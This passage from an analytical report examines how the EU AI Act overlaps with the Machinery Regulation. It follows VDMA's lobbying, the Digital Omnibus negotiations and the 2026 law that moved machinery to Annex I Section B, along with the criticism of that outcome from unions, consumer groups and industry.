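VDMA's case depends on whether the Machinery Regulation covers the risks that Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act address. Its fallback proposal of April 2026 allowed for incomplete coverage, because more specific product law would have taken precedence over the AI Act only to the extent that it dealt with the same risks.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to the AI Act in its special rules for safety systems that keep learning. These rules correspond to much of what the AI Act requires on risk management, logging and human oversight. But CECE and CECIMO, which signed the March 2026 statement describing existing rules as robust, had joined the earlier request to postpone the regulation's provisions on self-evolving systems, as IBF Solutions reported.

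The regulation covers networks that stop learning before sale much less thoroughly. TÜV AI.Lab argues that its AI-specific rules apply only to self-evolving systems and autonomous mobile machines, and so do not cover the finished models that matter most in practice. The general rule against dangerous control faults would still apply to such a model, but the special duty to record its decisions would not. Manufacturers who read "self-evolving" narrowly avoid a compulsory outside examination of frozen networks, but they also lose the best evidence that machinery law already regulates these networks.

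The clearest gap concerns data. TÜV AI.Lab's list of the regulation's AI provisions includes nothing comparable to the AI Act's Article 10, which governs the quality of training and test data. Bonefeld-Dahl illustrates why this matters with the example of a manufacturer that developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, because animals kept setting off its light barriers at night and stopping production. The company abandoned the project after reviewing the Act's requirements, which by her account included evidence about bias, security testing and monitoring after sale.

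She presents this as an innovation lost to paperwork, and repeated stops for animals are a real problem for a factory. But a light barrier stops the machine when anything breaks the beam, while a camera has to recognise people. It may miss someone who is crouching or using a wheelchair if its training images contained few such people, so evidence of bias is also evidence about safety. A careful risk assessment under machinery law should find the same weakness, but only the AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for it in the data.

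The other gap is fundamental rights, because machinery law aims to prevent physical harm and does not cover discrimination or privacy. This matters little for an AI that adjusts the stroke of a press but more for a camera that watches workers all day, although data protection law applies to that camera whichever section lists machinery.

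## The Digital Omnibus: the proposal, VDMA's response and the 2026 law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It would have postponed the high-risk rules, as VDMA wanted, but it left machinery in Section A of the Act's Annex I. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to move machinery to Section B, on terms that VDMA had partly opposed.

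### A delay tied to standards

The Commission's proposal would have replaced the fixed start dates of August 2026 and August 2027 with dates that depended on a Commission decision. Once the Commission decided that companies had adequate support for complying, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or guidelines, the rules would apply six months later to sensitive uses such as recruitment and twelve months later to AI in products. If the Commission had not decided in time, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

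A machine maker would have had the full twelve months only if the Commission had decided by 2 August 2027. VDMA's own expert, Gorenflos López, did not expect the last standards until December 2027, less than eight months before the latest date on which the rules could start. The proposal therefore allowed for a moderate delay in the standards, but not for all of the delay Gorenflos López expected. Manufacturers would also have known only the latest possible start date until the Commission decided.

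The proposal did not change how the AI Act and machinery law fit together. Machinery stayed in Section A, the two laws kept their different definitions of a safety component, and the press maker still needed AI standards to keep its right to self-assessment. The title of the Commission's proposal, given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists amendments to the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation but not the Machinery Regulation. The final law's title includes all three.

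### VDMA's first reaction

VDMA headlined its response "Fundamentally revise the AI Act, Data Act and Cyber Resilience Act!" In a two-sentence summary on its *European Policy* page, it described the omnibus as "initial relief" for industry, but not enough to keep Europe competitive in digital business. It took no position there on the conditional dates or Section B.

This response was cool by VDMA's standards. On the same page, VDMA greeted the final version of the EU's sustainability omnibus with "Common sense prevails" and expected "real relief" from the environmental omnibus. Its interest in the digital package also went beyond AI, and its *Digitalization & Industrie 4.0* page has an explainer for members on the proposed changes to the Data Act and the General Data Protection Regulation.

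In *EU Digital Package Falls Short for EU's Tech Manufacturers*, Orgalim's Guerzoni (2025) saw some "positive marginal changes" but wrote that the simplification of the AI Act was nowhere near what manufacturers needed. BDI's Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) warned in February that the proposal could add complexity unless lawmakers adjusted it. They wanted the EU to decide on the timetable separately, because the ordinary legislative procedure is slow and the first deadline was only months away.

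VDMA published its policy programme for the year, *Wachstumsimpulse schaffen, Reformen umsetzen!* (2026), in January. VDMA called omnibus laws an important tool for cutting bureaucracy and wanted the EU to keep using them. It also asked for uniform, industry-friendly conditions for AI across the single market and an end to third-party certification. VDMA did not turn these broad aims into detailed amendments until April.

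### Rauen's "last chance"

Mondaq describes how the Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move every law in Section A to Section B. The Council's negotiating position did not include this move. The two sides had to agree before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules would otherwise take effect.

Germany pressed for the industrial exemption. In April, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives that he would try to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" where possible, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

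While the negotiations were under way, Rauen said in a statement carried by PlasticPortal that the omnibus was "the last chance to ensure that the AI Act promotes innovation" and suits smaller companies. He said that Merz's call had come at exactly the right time and that the Parliament's initiative was a step in the right direction. He also said that lawmakers could simplify the rules for industrial AI without opening loopholes.

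Rauen's claim that the AI Act was delaying the spread of industrial AI is hard to reconcile with VDMA's own survey. In its January programme, VDMA reported that more than 90% of 195 companies planned to introduce AI in their processes or products by 2028. The biggest obstacle was a shortage of qualified staff, named by 45% of 144 respondents. The Act may still have slowed some projects, especially those involving safety functions, but the survey is not evidence that it was the main obstacle.

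### The April paper

On 22 April VDMA sent a four-page paper to Germany's labour and economy ministries, according to the Bundestag's lobby register. The paper responded to a compromise from Cyprus, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states. VDMA stood by its demand for Section B but complained that this solution now came with "complicated new provisions" and seemed less and less achievable.

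VDMA preferred to keep the original provisions if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, because it feared that a halfway solution would create more confusion than it removed. It probably meant only the provisions on overlapping laws, since it did not discuss the dates in the paper. If the position applied to the whole omnibus, it was risky, because machine makers would then have faced the original August 2027 deadline with few or no standards.

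The paper also included fallback wording in case machinery stayed in Section A. It covered three of the five changes in the Cypriot compromise.

Cyprus wanted to let the Commission adopt implementing acts that would stop parts of the AI Act from applying where a product law had similar requirements for AI. VDMA objected that the Council could do little to block such acts. It proposed an automatic rule instead, modelled on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific product law covered the risks addressed by Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

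The robot maker could have acted without waiting for the Commission, but it would have had to judge for itself where machinery law took over. For logging in a system that keeps learning, the answer is fairly clear, because machinery law has its own logging rule. Training data is harder, because machinery law has no equivalent of Article 10 but does cover the risk that a robot hits someone. VDMA's wording refers to the *risks* covered, so a manufacturer could have argued that Article 10 no longer applied to its camera. A market inspector could have argued the opposite, and a court might have had to settle the dispute.

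VDMA wanted to bring the AI Act's definition of a safety component closer to the one in machinery law. A part would have a safety function only if it was meant to protect people and the product could work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. An AI that both steers a robot arm and keeps it away from people might then have no safety function in the legal sense, because the robot cannot work without it.

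The wording would probably have achieved less than VDMA intended. It kept the alternative test, under which a part is also a safety component if its failure endangers people. The AI that steers the arm and the energy-saving AI in the metal press would both still have met that test. The clearest reduction in scope was the exclusion of AI whose failure could damage only property.

VDMA proposed rewording Article 43(3) so that a machine would not need outside conformity assessment merely because it contained high-risk AI. This would have helped the press maker most. A maker that followed the standards for presses could have assessed its own machine even if no AI standards existed. Outside assessment would have remained compulsory where machinery law required it, as it does for safety systems that keep learning.

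### The agreement and the votes

Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the negotiations broke down in late April over how to treat industrial AI that product law already covered. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. It moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules but kept the other Section A products under them.

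The Parliament's committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the August deadline.

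The law kept the Commission's latest possible dates for the high-risk rules, but their start no longer depends on whether the standards are ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. For products this is a one-year delay, half the minimum that BDI had asked for.

| | VDMA's request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, summer 2026 |
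|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules for AI in products | A postponement, with no stated length | 12 months after the Commission confirms adequate support, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Place of machinery in Annex I | At least machinery moves to Section B | Stays in Section A | Moves to Section B |
| New AI requirements in machinery law | No added wording on changes to health and safety requirements | None | The Commission must add them by delegated act |
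| Overlap with other product laws | All of Section A treated like Section B or, as a fallback, automatic priority for more specific product law | No new mechanism | The Commission may limit the AI Act through implementing acts |

For the products that stayed in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the law uses the implementing acts that VDMA had criticised. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance on how companies can comply with the least burden, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

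VDMA's verdict on the final law is unclear. Its April paper suggests that it had reason to be pleased with Section B but less so with the third row of the table. In it, VDMA asked lawmakers not to add wording on changes to essential health and safety requirements, but the law made such changes the condition for moving machinery.

DIGITALEUROPE, an ally of VDMA, welcomed the machinery exemption but called the deal a missed opportunity for makers of medical devices. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Bracy that the law "largely" removed machinery from the Act's scope, but that such minor steps would not solve the structural problems of EU digital law.

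### What the Commission must add to machinery law

The Commission must now write AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for machines. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what it has to carry over from the AI Act:

- the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight
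- the provider's quality management system (Article 17)
- the keeping of logs (Article 19)
- monitoring after sale (Article 72)
- the reporting of serious incidents (Article 73)

This is a much firmer commitment than the optional power in the Parliament's March text. It also means manufacturers gain less from the move. If the Commission carries over the whole list, the robot maker will still have to document its training images and run a quality management system, but under one law instead of two.

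The duty still leaves some discretion. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European policy on occupational risks, quotes it as ensuring that the "relevant requirements are reflected", and concludes that its effect will depend on the content of the delegated act. The list also omits the duties of the factory that uses the machine, such as informing workers. Machinery law mainly binds manufacturers, so any such duties will have to come from workplace safety and employment law.

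The move also does not settle which machines are affected. The new requirements will apply to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so Article 6(1) still determines which AI they cover. Manufacturers will still need to use the AI Act's wide definition of a safety component, and the Commission's disputed reading of the Part B list still matters.

The move also does not permanently solve the press maker's problem. For now, the AI Act's condition on self-assessment no longer applies to its machine. But the Machinery Regulation has its own condition for Part B machines, and once the AI requirements are in Annex III, the standards the maker applies will presumably have to cover them too. The law lets manufacturers use the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own, but this helps only if the AI Act's standards are finished.

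In the meantime, Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to follow the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

A recital of the law sets 2 August 2028 as the date by which the new requirements should apply, but recitals explain a law and do not bind in the way its articles do. According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission had started work on the delegated act by August 2026, but it is unclear how far it had got by the end of the year. If the Commission finishes late, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to machinery in the meantime, because machinery is no longer in Section A.

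### Criticism of the outcome

Ståhl and Romani of ETUC argue that the law leaves protections for workers uncertain, because nobody yet knows how each requirement will carry over. They want the Commission to act well before 2028, with a clear timetable and milestones. They also warn against narrowing the definition of a safety component further, since this could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk group. VDMA had asked for a narrower definition in April.

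Their forklift example, in which an AI fails to brake for a colleague and leaves no record of why, supports only part of this criticism. If the forklift's AI keeps learning, machinery law will require it to record its safety decisions from January 2027. If the manufacturer builds in a network that no longer learns, the AI may not have been high-risk under the original Act either, because forklifts are not on the Part B list. The example fits best where a supplier sells the detection system separately, with a network that no longer learns. Such a system would have needed logs from August 2027 and will now need them from August 2028, provided the delegated act is on time.

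That year comes from the postponement, not the move to Section B, because machinery would have had the same August 2028 date under Section A. Ståhl and Romani also overstate their case when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since it has special rules for safety systems that learn. Their argument about the period after August 2028 is stronger. Under Section A, the requirements would have applied automatically on that date, but now they depend on the Commission finishing a text and keeping its content intact.

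The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the machinery exemption and to the Commission's new powers over other sectors. Its director general, Agustin Reyna, told Bracy that the deal "creates dangerous loopholes and confusion for both businesses and consumers". According to Köver, BEUC feared that the Commission could take further AI systems out of the Act without a new law. The power is narrower than this fear suggests, because the Commission may use it only where a product law already has similar requirements for AI, though much will depend on how similar the Commission thinks they have to be.

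Some in industry thought the law did too little. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called the postponement the "bare minimum" and saw little genuine simplification.

### How much was VDMA's doing?

The law gave VDMA the main change it wanted. VDMA had been lobbying for changes since before the proposal. According to Table.Media's *Digital regulation* (2025), in August 2025 it joined ZVEI, the chemical industry association VCI and a pharmaceutical association in a letter to Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, criticising excessive EU digital rules. Ståhl and Romani attribute the removal of machinery to "sustained lobbying by sections of the machinery industry", but do not single out VDMA.

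VDMA's April paper can have had only a limited effect, because the Parliament had voted to move all of Section A almost four weeks before VDMA sent the paper. Another 48 associations had also asked for the move in March. Merz had his own reasons to support German industry, and many companies and associations were lobbying his government. The labour ministry, one of the two ministries that received VDMA's paper, had also heard from the trade union confederation DGB, which opposed the move.

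The paper may have had more influence in the final two weeks. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says that negotiators presented the machinery change at short notice and that it long remained contentious. The result is also closer to VDMA's minimum demand, which covered machinery alone, than to its allies' broader demand.

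But that match has simpler explanations. Parliament wanted to move all the laws and the Council had proposed moving none, so moving one was an obvious compromise. Machinery was also the easiest choice to defend, because machinery law already had some requirements specific to AI. Stronger evidence of VDMA's influence would be a German negotiating paper that used its arguments or wording, or an account from someone in the talks.
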